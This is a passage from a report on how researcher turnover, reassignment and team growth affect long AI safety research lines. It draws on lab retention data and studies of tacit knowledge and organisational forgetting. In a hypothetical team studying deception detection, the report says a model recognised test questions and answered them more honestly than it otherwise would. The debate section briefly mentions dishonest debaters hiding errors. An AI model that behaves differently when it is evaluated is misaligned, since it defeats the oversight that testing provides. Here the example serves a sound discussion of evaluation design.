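# How short researcher tenures affect long-running AI safety projects

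## What long-running AI safety projects need from the people who run them

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, accident or the pursuit of goals that nobody meant them to have. Some projects run for many years, often longer than the researchers who run them stay in their jobs. Researchers join a competitor, start a company, or are moved to other work by their employer. How these moves affect the projects is partly a question about AI and partly the older question of how any organisation retains what its members know.

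*Alignment* is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Ordinary testing can miss alignment failures. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that a model may score well on its training objective and still act unsafely in a different setting. Alignment is narrower than AI safety as a whole. The forum post *PSA* argues that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent systems, and that the rest of the safety community contributes to that goal more indirectly.

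A *frontier lab* is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Alignment staff at these labs maintain products as well as doing research. Anthropic's *Alignment* team page lists training methods and datasets for its model Claude and tests of how the company's models behave, alongside research on the risks of future systems.

A *research line* is a series of projects on one question or method that runs for years. A researcher's *stay* is the time they spend with one employer. Labour economists usually call this "tenure", but in a university that word means a professor's permanent post. *Institutional memory* is the part of an organisation's past work that it can still use, whether it is kept by people or in records, code or routines.

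### Why some safety work takes years

Interpretability is research on how neural networks work inside. Its most ambitious branch tries to reverse-engineer them. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the billions of numbers that make up a large model, and researchers try to work out from those numbers what procedures the model carries out. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes Elhage and colleagues, who compared this to turning a program's binaries back into readable source code.

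Researchers have to build the tools for this work before they can get answers from it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) mentions two that the company developed over several years: sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into simpler features, and attribution graphs, which trace how such features influence one another as the model produces an answer. It adds that these tools "don't speak for themselves". Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a full understanding of a model's mechanisms as a long-term agenda, which Anthropic's team has recently ranked below work expected to produce results sooner.

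Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot check unaided. In debate, one method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct and a human decides which is right. The method relies on the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose.

The mathematics behind that hope keeps changing. The 2018 proposal showed that a judge who can solve only easy problems could in principle certify answers to everything in a much harder class, PSPACE. This class contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers then ran into obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater spreads an error over so many steps that even an honest opponent cannot find it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) retraces the work since then.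 Researchers proved protocols correct for limited classes of problem, and a later protocol made progress on obfuscation. The newest protocol handles the same problems as that later one but is simpler to run and analyse. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) reconsiders the starting point. It argues that the theory should concern what a system can learn, because no AI is likely to solve the worst cases of problems this hard.

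Experiments on debate are slow for a different reason, which is that superhuman AI, their real subject, does not exist yet. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls for experiments that simulate the future gap in ability between people and superhuman AI, using both language models and human participants. Language models would be cheaper judges, but they may be poor substitutes for people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) states its finding in its title, and if that finding holds up, researchers will have to keep recruiting people. Other work depends on the results. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a particular system is safe, but the argument relies on a protocol that was then unpublished and on research that nobody had yet done.

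Researchers in the mathematical theory of agents, often called agent foundations, look for definitions and theorems about systems that model the world and act on it to reach goals. Standard theory places the agent outside its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares such an agent to someone playing a video game. A real AI system, however, is part of the world it acts on. It is smaller than that world, so it cannot hold a complete model of it, and it may be able to alter itself.

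Progress here is slower still. Researchers usually start from AIXI, a formula for an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter set out at length in a 2005 book. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, and no computer could run it. Researchers have long said that it fails when the agent is part of its environment. Twenty years after the book, Wyeth and Hutter set out to state those failures precisely and prove them in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) draws on both Hutter's theory and the 2019 survey to build a replacement.

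The field has also produced firm results, such as a 2025 proof by Richens and colleagues, cited in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026). It shows that an agent that can observe its whole environment and act deterministically must contain a model of its world if it performs well enough on a sufficiently rich family of multi-step tasks. But Alex Altair, an independent researcher, wrote in *My research agenda in agent foundations* that even incremental results would take years. He expected something fit for a paper by the end of year three and a substantial body of results, possibly negative ones, by the end of year six.

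AI agents are now shortening some of this work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how the safety start-up Resolution turned a deep theorem from geometry into about 600,000 lines of computer-checked mathematics in roughly a week. One researcher worked with agents on a short plan and a detailed 112-page one, then handed the execution over to them. The team had chosen the theorem because they expected it to help explain how trained networks generalise. This suggests that agents may shorten projects most where someone can write out the full plan, and less where the hard part is knowing what to plan.

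### What a research line accumulates

After a few years, a line of research has built up assets besides its publications. The sorting below is a judgement about where each kind is mostly held, and nobody has measured this in AI labs.

| What accumulates | What records hold | What people hold |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Papers, internal reports, data | A sense of which results to trust, and how far |
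| Code | The programs and their documentation | The reasons for the design, and the knack of repairing it |
| Failed attempts | Experiment logs, if someone kept them | Most of the explanation of why an attempt failed |
| Judgement about what to try next | Research agendas and plans | Nearly all the rest |
| Working relationships | Almost nothing | Everything, and between people rather than in any one of them |
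| Agreed access to computing power | Budgets and allocations | The standing to win a renewal |

Much of the right-hand column is *tacit knowledge*, which is what a person knows how to do but has not written down, or cannot fully write down. Some teams try to write more of it down. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the archive of its interpretability research, contains papers, exercises, rough video talks, a description of the team's software for studying large models, and a series of short updates. In one issue of *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) released the code for an improved way of reading concepts out of a model's middle layers. According to its introduction, the issue should be treated like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Some of the points in the series will probably never get a paper, and without the updates, only the people in the room would have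 known them.

Even a full technical record can leave out the purpose of the work, which is what newcomers most need to know. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) gives an overview of a programme, dating from 2018, to develop a general mathematical theory of agents. It says that most of the programme's written output was technical and left readers unsure what the mathematics was for. Its author had been explaining the motivation "again and again in private conversations", and wrote the overview partly to avoid having to keep doing so. If the author had left the field a year earlier, the theorems would have survived, but much of the reason for proving them might have been lost.

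Judgement about what to try next is the hardest asset to classify, because researchers disagree about whether anyone can pass it on. In the discussion below Altair's agenda, one commenter says of research taste that "no one really understands what that is or how to get it". Another replies that it need not be so mysterious, though acquiring it takes deliberate effort. If the second commenter is right, a good handover could transfer some of this judgement, but if the first is right, the project loses it when the researcher leaves.

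Researchers also disagree about whether newcomers can take up an existing line of work at all. The alignment researcher Nate Soares has argued that people in the field do not "stack", meaning that adding researchers to one programme does little to speed it up. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* rejects this for its own programme, citing a stock of well-defined problems that people could work on in parallel. Both may be right about different programmes. A programme with such a stock can replace a departing member more easily than one that depends on a single person's sense of direction.

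Authorship gives a rough hint of how far a line of research has kept the same people. In debate theory, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) cites papers from 2024, 2025 and 2026 that Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras all co-wrote. The papers are public, so others can build on them, and the reference list doesn't show whether the research needed those three people or whether they simply kept liking the problem.

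Working relationships and computing power are easy to overlook because neither looks like knowledge. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that research programmes depend on trust, institutional knowledge and teams that work together over long periods, though it offers no measurements. It also lists access to computing power among the things that top researchers care about most. A long project needs somebody to keep renewing that access, because even if the current allocation is on file, a person has to argue for the next one.

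### Four events behind the word "turnover"

This hypothetical example follows a team of five at a frontier lab, three years into a project to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Ruth leads the team, chose its research question, and persuades management every few months to renew its computing allocation. Imran wrote most of the software. Sofia runs the experiments and remembers which ones failed. Karl does the theory, mostly at a whiteboard with Sofia. Mei joined in the spring and is learning from the others.

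A rival lab hires Imran away. The team keeps his code, which belongs to the employer, and still has Ruth's sense of direction and the computing allocation. It loses his knowledge of why the software works as it does. Repairs that took him an hour take Sofia three days, and she cannot ask him for help because he now works for a competitor and owes his old employer confidentiality. The rival gains his skill and may or may not use it on safety.

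Suppose instead that Ruth founds a company to pursue the same question, and Karl goes with her. The lab keeps every file but loses the person who decided what to try next, the person management trusted with the computing power, and the partnership between Karl and Sofia. Ruth and Karl still work together, though they will have to rebuild the software and find their own computers. Their line of research could well continue at the company while the original project stalls, so the field may keep what the lab has lost.

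Reassignment is harder to notice than a departure because it doesn't change retention figures, which count who is still with the employer. Management moves Sofia to a group that tests models before release. The project loses her working hours, but at first it can still draw on what she remembers. She has access to the old logs, and Mei can ask her over lunch why last year's experiment failed. Sofia could also come back. But as the months pass, she will forget details, and her new group will want her full attention.

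In the last version, management dissolves the team and spreads its members across product groups. The computing allocation lapses, nobody maintains the software, and nobody is responsible for deciding what to try next. The project's institutional memory is intact on paper, since at first everyone is still at the company and no documents are missing, but none of the five has the time or authority to put together what each of them knows. Some may then resign because the work they came for has ended, so dissolution can lead to the other kinds of departure as well.

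In an employer's count of resignations, Imran's move and Ruth's would look much alike, and Sofia's reassignment and the dissolution would not appear, though the dissolution does the project the most harm. Anyone studying how short stays affect long safety projects needs to find out three things: what a team loses when somebody leaves and how much of it a successor can recover; which research lines stop and which move to a new employer with their people; and whether researchers who expect to leave or be reassigned favour projects they can finish in time. This last effect would not depend on anyone leaving, because a researcher who expected to stay two years but stayed eight may never have started an eight-year project.

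## How long researchers stay and how fast teams turn over

Most public data on how long people stay at frontier labs comes from firms that collect career profiles, largely from LinkedIn, and count who has changed employers. The two main datasets cover whole companies or broad classes of technical staff. Neither has separate figures for safety staff, so any conclusions about safety teams have to be inferred from the wider workforce.

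### Two-year retention at four companies

A *retention rate* is the share of people hired who are still with the employer after a stated period. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers to guide its investments, found two-year retention rates of 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

These percentages include recruiters, lawyers and salespeople as well as researchers. People write their own LinkedIn profiles, and some leave out dates or get them wrong. Meta's AI group has no LinkedIn page separate from the rest of the company, so Meta's figure is weak evidence about its AI researchers. DeepMind's figure may be slightly too high. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports that DeepMind was holding some researchers to noncompete clauses of six to twelve months, with normal pay but no work. Those researchers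 might well still list DeepMind as their employer.

The figures are also getting old. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the Anthropic group consists of people hired between 2021 and early 2023, before most of the company's growth. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautioned that small headcounts and short histories made retention at Anthropic and OpenAI hard to assess. The next edition of the SignalFire report (2026) has no new retention figures for the labs.

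There is little data on safety staff alone beyond one former employee's estimate, reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on long-term AI risks had left within several months. Better data would still be hard to interpret because the groups are so small. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) roughly estimates that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. If a safety group hired 50 people who each had an 80% chance of staying two years, the measured rate could fall anywhere from about 69% to 91% by chance alone. In a group that size, chance could account for nearly the whole gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

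### From retention to the length of a project

A project leader needs to know how many of today's team will still be there in four or six years. The simplest estimate assumes that people leave at a constant yearly rate, h, however long they have already stayed. The share remaining after T years is then e^(-hT). Anthropic's 80% retention after two years gives h = -ln(0.80)/2, or about 0.11 a year. At that rate, 80% of the team stays for the first two years and 80% of those stay for the next two, so 64% remain after four years.

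| Company | After two years (measured) | Departure rate h | After four years (estimated) | After six years (estimated) | Three named people all there after four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 0.11 | 64% | 51% | 26% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 0.12 | 61% | 47% | 23% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 0.20 | 45% | 30% | 9% |
| Meta | 64% | 0.22 | 41% | 26% | 7% |

Alex Altair expected to need six years for a substantial body of results in agent foundations. If people left at OpenAI's rate, fewer than a third of those who began such a plan would still be there at the end.

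The last column is the four-year share cubed, since all three people have to stay. A project depends on all three if each knows something the others don't, like Imran, Sofia and Karl in the earlier example. The outlook is far better if any one of them could carry on the work, because the chance that at least one is still there after four years is 95% at Anthropic and 83% at OpenAI. So the same departure rate can threaten one project much more than another, depending on how much the members' knowledge overlaps.

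These calculations treat the three decisions as independent, but researchers often leave in groups. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic. Two AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed shortly afterwards, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). In the extreme case where all three people always stay or leave together, at Anthropic's rate, the chance that all three last four years would rise from 26% to 64%, and the chance of losing all three would rise from 5% to 36%.

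The constant rate is also doubtful, because some people are more settled than others. Suppose half of OpenAI's hires have a 94% chance of staying through any two-year period and the other half have a 40% chance. The average matches the measured 67%, but 52% would remain after four years, compared with 45% at a constant rate, because most of the second half would have left in the first two years. Even very settled people, however, leave when conditions change. David Silver left DeepMind in 2026 after nearly 13 years, and Jeff Dean left that August after 27 years at Google.

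Large technology companies have existed long enough to provide a rough check on the four-year retention estimates for DeepMind and OpenAI. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) found that four-year retention of engineers at the large companies fell from nearly 59% in 2015 to just over 52% in 2024. It left out the newer AI labs, which had no long-term data. The 2024 figure lies between the DeepMind and OpenAI estimates, so they are at least plausible. The 2026 edition of SignalFire's annual report puts engineers' attrition at 12 large technology companies at about 9%. If that is a yearly rate and applied equally to new hires, 69% of them would remain after four years, well above the measured 52%. Part of the gap may come from comparing different companies and years, but a gap would also appear if newcomers leave faster than veterans.

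### Hires for every person who leaves

Zeki Data, a British data company, measures how many people a company hires for each one who leaves. Its analysis, which Nolan reported in August 2026, tracks 20,900 research scientists, research engineers and similar technical staff at ten companies, and excludes managers, executives and interns. This group is closer to the researchers this report covers than SignalFire's is. Zeki relies on public information, so it may miss some people.

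In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people in these roles for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. At DeepMind, the ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

The sixfold fall in DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures could reflect slower hiring as well as more departures. A lab of 1,000 people that loses 100 a year has a ratio of 12 if it hires 1,200 and 2 if it hires 200. Weaker recruitment probably explains some of DeepMind's fall, though the ratio alone doesn't show how much. DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa dropped from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26.

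Zeki's finding that DeepMind had a net loss in language and multimodal models has a similar problem. Of the people who left in the past 12 months, 19.2% specialised in those areas, against 15.6% of those who joined. But if DeepMind hired two people for each one who left, about 31 such specialists joined for every 19 who left, so their number would have grown even if their share of the staff fell.

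SignalFire's 2025 ratios for engineers are very different, with 2.68 hires per departure at Anthropic and 2.18 at OpenAI, according to OODA Loop. SignalFire and the other firm count different jobs over different periods, but that hardly seems enough to explain a gap between 2.68 and 22.

Growth rates offer a way to test SignalFire's and Zeki's ratios of hires to departures. If a company makes k hires for each departure, it gains k - 1 people per departure, so dividing its yearly growth rate by k - 1 gives the year's departures as a share of its starting headcount. Zeki reports that Anthropic's research and engineering staff have grown by roughly 152% a year since 2022. At that rate, SignalFire's ratio implies yearly departures equal to 90% of starting headcount, which is hard to reconcile with SignalFire's own finding that 80% of hires stay two years. Zeki's ratio implies about 7%. For OpenAI,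 which grew by 97% a year, SignalFire's ratio implies 82% and Zeki's 21%, while SignalFire's retention figure implies that about 18% leave each year. The test is crude, since it combines one year's ratio with average growth over several years, but Zeki's ratios fit the retention figures better for both companies.

Many of the people who leave join a competitor. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In 2025, SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic than the reverse. It attributed some of this to Anthropic's novelty and to the size of DeepMind's established team, which gives rivals more people to recruit from.

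### How growth dilutes what a team remembers

Growth alone can dilute a company's institutional memory. If headcount grows by a fraction g each year, the company is (1 + g)² times as large after two years, so the people who were there at the start make up only 1/(1 + g)² of the staff, even if none of them have left. The table applies this formula to Zeki's growth rates. Its last column also accounts for departures, assuming that existing staff leave at the rate SignalFire measured among new hires.

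| Company | Yearly growth | There for two years or more, if nobody left | The same, allowing for departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | 16% | 13% |
| OpenAI | 97% | 26% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 62% | 48% |

At Anthropic, growth lowers the share much more than departures do. Growth alone brings it down to 16%, and departures lower it by another three percentage points.

A direct count of LinkedIn profiles gives a roughly similar result. BestHub's *Anthropic's Hiring Secret* describes a researcher who collected the 5,306 profiles listing Anthropic as the current employer and narrowed them to 1,680 engineers. As of June 2026, 53% of those engineers had joined within the past 12 months, according to BestHub's *What Types of Engineers Anthropic Hires*. Growth of 152% with no departures would make that share 60%. Both articles are second-hand summaries, and the engineers they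 cover overlap only partly with Zeki's research staff.

Dilution does less harm than departure because the people who remember earlier work are still on the team, but more colleagues depend on each of them. If Ruth's team of five grew at Anthropic's rate, it would have about 32 members after two years, and each of the original five would have more than five newcomers to bring up to date. At DeepMind's rate, it would have eight members, three of them new. The newcomers may be experienced, since BestHub gives the median experience of Anthropic's engineers as 12.2 years, but even someone with 12 years at Google would need to be told why Sofia's experiment failed last spring.

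A safety team may of course grow faster or more slowly than the company around it. No published figures settle which.

### Comparison with ordinary jobs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median years of tenure with current employer* measures how long American employees had been with their employer when surveyed, so it covers only jobs that had not yet ended. In January 2024, the median was 4.3 years in computer and mathematical occupations, 3.7 years in the life, physical and social sciences, and 3.9 years for all workers. EconoTimes' *Median U.S. Job Tenure Rebounds to 4.1 Years in January 2026* (2026) reports that the median for all workers has since risen to 4.1 years, with 3.0 years for those aged 25 to 34.

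Comparing the labs with these medians requires an assumption about growth. If a company's size and departure rate h are constant, the median time its current staff have served is ln(2)/h. That would be 6.2 years at Anthropic, 5.6 at DeepMind and 3.5 at OpenAI, which would put the first two above the 4.3 years for computer occupations and OpenAI below it.

The labs are growing, however, so more of their staff are recent arrivals, and the formula for median time served becomes ln(2)/(h + ln(1 + g)). With Zeki's growth rates, the median drops to about eight months at Anthropic, nine or ten months at OpenAI and just under two years at DeepMind. Anthropic has the lowest median of the three, although its people are the least likely to leave. Retention is more useful for judging whether a particular colleague will still be there in four years, while median time served better indicates how much the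 average colleague knows about the last four years.

The official figures give another reason to doubt the constant rate. If people left at the same rate throughout and employment were steady, a median of 4.1 years would put about 16% of workers in their first year with an employer. In January 2026, 20.6% had been with their employer for a year or less. Across the economy, people seem to leave jobs fastest when they have just started them. If safety researchers do the same, those who have already lasted two years are more likely to stay for a long project than the table of retention rates suggests.

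### The AlphaFold2 team

By August 2026, 13 of the 29 named authors on DeepMind's AlphaFold2 paper had left the company, according to the Zeki data that Nolan reports. The paper, published in *Nature* in July 2021, describes a system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its genetic sequence. This is only one team, and its work was not on AI safety, but the project did take a large specialised group several years.

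These losses, which Nolan calls heavy, are close to what DeepMind's ordinary departure rate would produce. Two-year retention of 78% implies that about 54% of a group remain after five years. For 29 people, that is between 15 and 16, and 16 had stayed. One team isn't enough to validate this calculation, particularly since these authors were established staff and SignalFire followed new hires. Still, a project can apparently lose almost half its people in five years through ordinary turnover.

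Reassignments may have affected the team more than resignations. According to Nolan, the *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had moved most of the paper's original authors to other work during the previous year. If "most" means at least 15 of the 29, and none of those 15 were among the 13 who left, at most one author would still be on the original work. Some people probably changed projects before resigning, so the number remaining could be higher.

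Some of the new assignments used the team's old knowledge more than others. Enzyme design, genomics and drug discovery at Isomorphic Labs, another Alphabet company, all draw on an understanding of proteins. Nuclear fusion and projects related to Gemini, Google's main AI model, draw on it much less. The team also dispersed after finishing what it set out to do, which disrupts a line of research less than losing people halfway through.

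Other teams have lost members much faster. TechRepublic reports that only 3 of the 14 researchers who wrote the 2023 paper on Llama, Meta's language model, were still at the company. If they had left at Meta's company-wide rate, nearly six would have remained even after four years. Researchers who write famous papers get more job offers than most employees, so a company's average may be a poor guide to how long a long-running project will keep the people it needs most.

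### Reported reasons for moving

Researchers have explained their moves in interviews and farewell posts, but nobody has measured how much each reason matters. Money is a prominent one. Axios reports that some researchers want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before those companies go public, and that some expect AI to take over enough of their work to weaken their bargaining position. Researchers also mention computing power, influence over what a lab builds and the freedom to choose their own technical approach. Lilian Weng, who left the start-up Thinking Machines Lab in 2026, said that being a co-founder was harming her health. DeepMind staff told Nolan about rivals' cash offers, falling morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and some disliked the lab's turn towards Gemini. Zeki's researchers suspect that stricter rules on publishing also made DeepMind less attractive.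 Concern about safety can draw people to a lab or drive them out. Nolan (2025) reports that Anthropic's commitment to safety appears to have attracted some top engineers, while Tech Brew (2026) connects a series of resignations at AI companies early that year with the conflict between user safety and revenue. Safety researchers presumably feel that conflict more than most of their colleagues, so their departure rate could change sharply with a lab's policies even if the company-wide rate barely changes.

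## What a team loses when an experienced researcher leaves

How much a departure harms a project depends on what the person knew, how much of that is also written down or known to colleagues, and how long a successor needs to work out the rest. Nobody has published measurements of this inside an AI lab. The closest evidence is about laser builders, weapons plants, shipyards, ambulance crews and inventors, and some of it applies to AI safety research better than the rest.

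### What a successor has to rediscover

The hypothetical team described earlier is looking for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Sofia, who has run its experiments for three years, leaves for another job, and Mei takes over her work.

Sofia had tried twelve versions of a deception detector that didn't work, and the team published only the thirteenth. She logged the settings and scores of eight of the failures. Mei, her replacement, is a good researcher, so she will think of many of the same ideas. If she retries half of the four unlogged versions, at two weeks each, she loses a month. The logged failures may do more harm. Two of them failed because of a bug in the data, which Sofia found later and mentioned to Karl but never added to the log. Mei sees only the low scores, so she drops two ideas that might have worked.

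The reasons behind an evaluation's design are even easier to lose. The team tests its detector on 400 questions. There used to be 460, but Sofia removed 60 because the model seemed to recognise them as test questions and answered them more honestly than usual. Mei wants a larger test, finds the 60 in an old folder and puts them back, which makes the model look more honest than it is. Nothing crashes, so Mei has no reason to investigate and may never find out.

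Losing knowledge of an internal tool's quirks usually does less harm, provided that someone notices the fault. Suppose the team's software drops the end of any text above a certain length. Before she left, Sofia always shortened her inputs. When Mei gets strange results, she asks Imran, who wrote the software, and has an answer the same afternoon. If Imran has left too, she might need a week or two to find the cause.

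Sofia could have written all this down in a day. She didn't, partly because nobody would have thanked her for it and partly because she couldn't tell which parts of her knowledge Mei would need.

### Tacit knowledge in laboratories and weapons plants

Some knowledge is hard to write down even for someone who tries. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." One of his examples was that people can pick out a friend's face among thousands of strangers but cannot explain how in a way that would let someone else do it.

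The sociologist Harry Collins found the same problem in physics. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, which produces pulses of infrared light from carbon dioxide at ordinary atmospheric pressure. Laboratories in Britain tried to copy it, and Collins interviewed their scientists for *The TEA Set* (1974). None of them had built a working laser from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had all talked to someone with a working laser, often over a long period, though some who did this still failed. No one succeeded by talking only to an intermediary who had never built one.

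Collins later pointed out that scientists can pass on habits whose importance neither side recognises. Early builders did not know that one of the laser's electrical leads had to be short, but those who closely copied a working laser made it short anyway. Mei might likewise have picked up Sofia's habit of shortening inputs just by sitting next to her. The failure of intermediaries to pass on know-how is a problem for a team with high turnover. If Sofia shows Karl how she reads an ambiguous result, and Karl, who never runs experiments himself, explains it to Mei a year later, little of it may reach her.

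For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American bomb designers, who relied on judgement learned from older colleagues to decide when to trust their computer simulations. The history of other countries' programmes also suggested that documents were not enough. Soviet scientists had detailed intelligence on the American bomb, and British scientists had worked on it themselves, but both countries still needed years to build their own. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers retired without training successors, the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons, and a later generation would have to reinvent them. Reinvention would presumably be quicker, since the new designers would know that such a weapon can work.

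The US government's Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank, a classified material used in some nuclear warheads, until 1989. Around 2000, the government decided to refurbish the warheads and needed more Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Working out how to make Fogbank again delayed the refurbishment by about a year and cost about $70 million.

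According to a 2009 article in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, an impurity in one of the original ingredients turned out to be essential. Modern purification removed it, so the new batches failed. The original workers had not known the impurity mattered, so even a perfect record of what they knew would have left it out.

AI experiments are easier to copy than lasers or warhead materials. A lab can copy code, data and a trained model exactly, so manual skill matters much less. This does little to help Mei, who has the file of 60 questions but doesn't know why it looks as it does. Fogbank is also an extreme case, because production had stopped for about a decade and nearly everyone had left. A safety team that replaces one member within a few months faces a much smaller problem. A lab that shelves a line of research and tries to revive it years later is a closer parallel.

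### A model of organisational forgetting

Economists usually treat an organisation's experience as a stock that grows with practice and shrinks with time:

K(t) = λK(t-1) + q(t)

K(t) is the stock of useful experience at the end of period t, and K(t-1) is the stock one period earlier. The term q(t) is the experience gained during period t, which researchers might count in ships built or experiments run. λ (lambda) is the share of the old stock that is still useful one period later, so 1 - λ is the rate of forgetting.

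Suppose a team has 100 units of experience, keeps 70% of them each quarter, and gains 30 more from its work. It stays at 100, so in this model the team has to keep working just to maintain what it knows. If the work stops, its experience falls to 70 units after one quarter, then to 49, 34, and 24 by the end of the year.

The best-known estimates of λ come from the Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built to a single design during the Second World War. The labour needed per ship fell by 55% between December 1941 and December 1944, according to *Learning and forgetting in the jet fighter aircraft industry* (Bongers, 2017). In 1990, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated that the yards lost knowledge almost as fast as they gained it, with only 3.2% of a yard's knowledge at the start of a year remaining at the end.

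Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, later found much less forgetting, and possibly none, using original records from the National Archives and allowing for changes in what the yards were building. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post, quotes a summary by Hidalgo that puts the 1990 estimate at 15% to 25% a month and Thompson's at 3% to 6%. Hidalgo concludes that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right at 6% a month, but at 3% it would take nearly two years.

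The Liberty shipbuilders may have learned less than it seemed. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) found that estimates of learning changed once he counted the yards' new equipment, and that some of the gain in productivity came with a loss of quality.

*Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a study of aircraft production by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had worked as economists at the manufacturer McDonnell Douglas. They looked at strikes, during which supervisors and managers kept the line going without the production workers. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. Shortages of parts, strikes and airlines' demands for spare parts explained much of what earlier researchers had attributed to forgetting. Anyone studying an AI safety project would have to watch for the same mistake.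 If the project slows down after an experienced researcher leaves, the departure may be the cause, but so may a cut in computing power that month.

Forgetting also happens outside assembly lines. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* found it in 2,732 quality-improvement projects at 295 suppliers of a car maker. Such projects involve diagnosing problems as well as repeating a routine, which makes them a little more like research.

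### Separating people who leave from people who forget

The basic model does not distinguish between a worker who forgets and a worker who leaves. Argote and her colleagues found no significant effect of hiring and firing in the shipyards, but turnover rates are a crude measure because they count the loss of a veteran the same as the loss of a beginner. Retention figures for AI labs have the same weakness.

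In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet (2011) followed individual ambulance paramedics in Mississippi. They reconstructed each paramedic's experience from about 613,000 runs to injured patients between 1991 and 2005. For the last five of those years, they measured performance by how long it took from the alert to get the patient to hospital. Dispatchers sent whichever ambulance was near and free, so experienced crews did not systematically get easier or harder cases.

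They found that companies as a whole kept about 70% of their experience from one quarter to the next. The table shows this figure and the shipyard estimates on the same scale.

| Estimate | Lost each month | Left after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, Argote and colleagues | 15–25% | 3–14% |
| Liberty ships, Thompson, as Hidalgo summarises him | 3–6% | 48–69% |
| Ambulance companies, David and Brachet | about 11% | about 24% |

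David and Brachet estimated a separate retention rate, γ, for the experience of former employees. After one quarter, a company still benefited from 77% of the experience of people who had stayed, but only 37% of the experience of those who had left. Compounded over a year, those rates fall to 35% and 2%.

At these rates, a team of five with 20 units of experience each would keep 77 of its 100 units after three months if everyone stayed. If one person left, it would keep 69, with 62 from the four who stayed and 7 from the one who left. Of the 31 units lost, 23 would be lost to ordinary forgetting and eight to the departure. David and Brachet attribute about 62% of organisational forgetting to turnover, but they calculate this for an average paramedic whom the company replaces with a beginner. In a team where four out of five people stay, turnover accounts for only about a quarter of the loss.

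The same model gives a rough idea of how long a successor needs to catch up. If the predecessor's stock of experience had levelled off, a newcomer who starts with none and gains it at the usual pace has a share 1 - λⁿ of that stock after n quarters. With λ at 0.77, that is 65% after one year and 88% after two. This assumes that newcomers learn as fast as veterans. David and Brachet could not reject that hypothesis for paramedics, though their estimate was imprecise.

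Ambulance runs lasted 36 minutes on average, and a paramedic with 50% more experience shortened them by about 40 seconds, so losing experience did not slow them much. The same loss would probably do more harm to a research project, because a researcher has no protocols like a paramedic's for deciding what to try next.

In the ambulance data, each extra day since a paramedic's last injury call made the next one about one second longer. Sofia's knowledge of her old project might fade in a similar way if she moved to another group in the same lab, so her old team would do better to ask its questions early.

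### Deaths as natural experiments

Researchers cannot learn much by comparing teams that lost someone with teams that did not. People may resign because a project is already failing, and its later results would have been poor even if they had stayed. Several economists have therefore studied early deaths, which are much less likely to be related to how the work was going.

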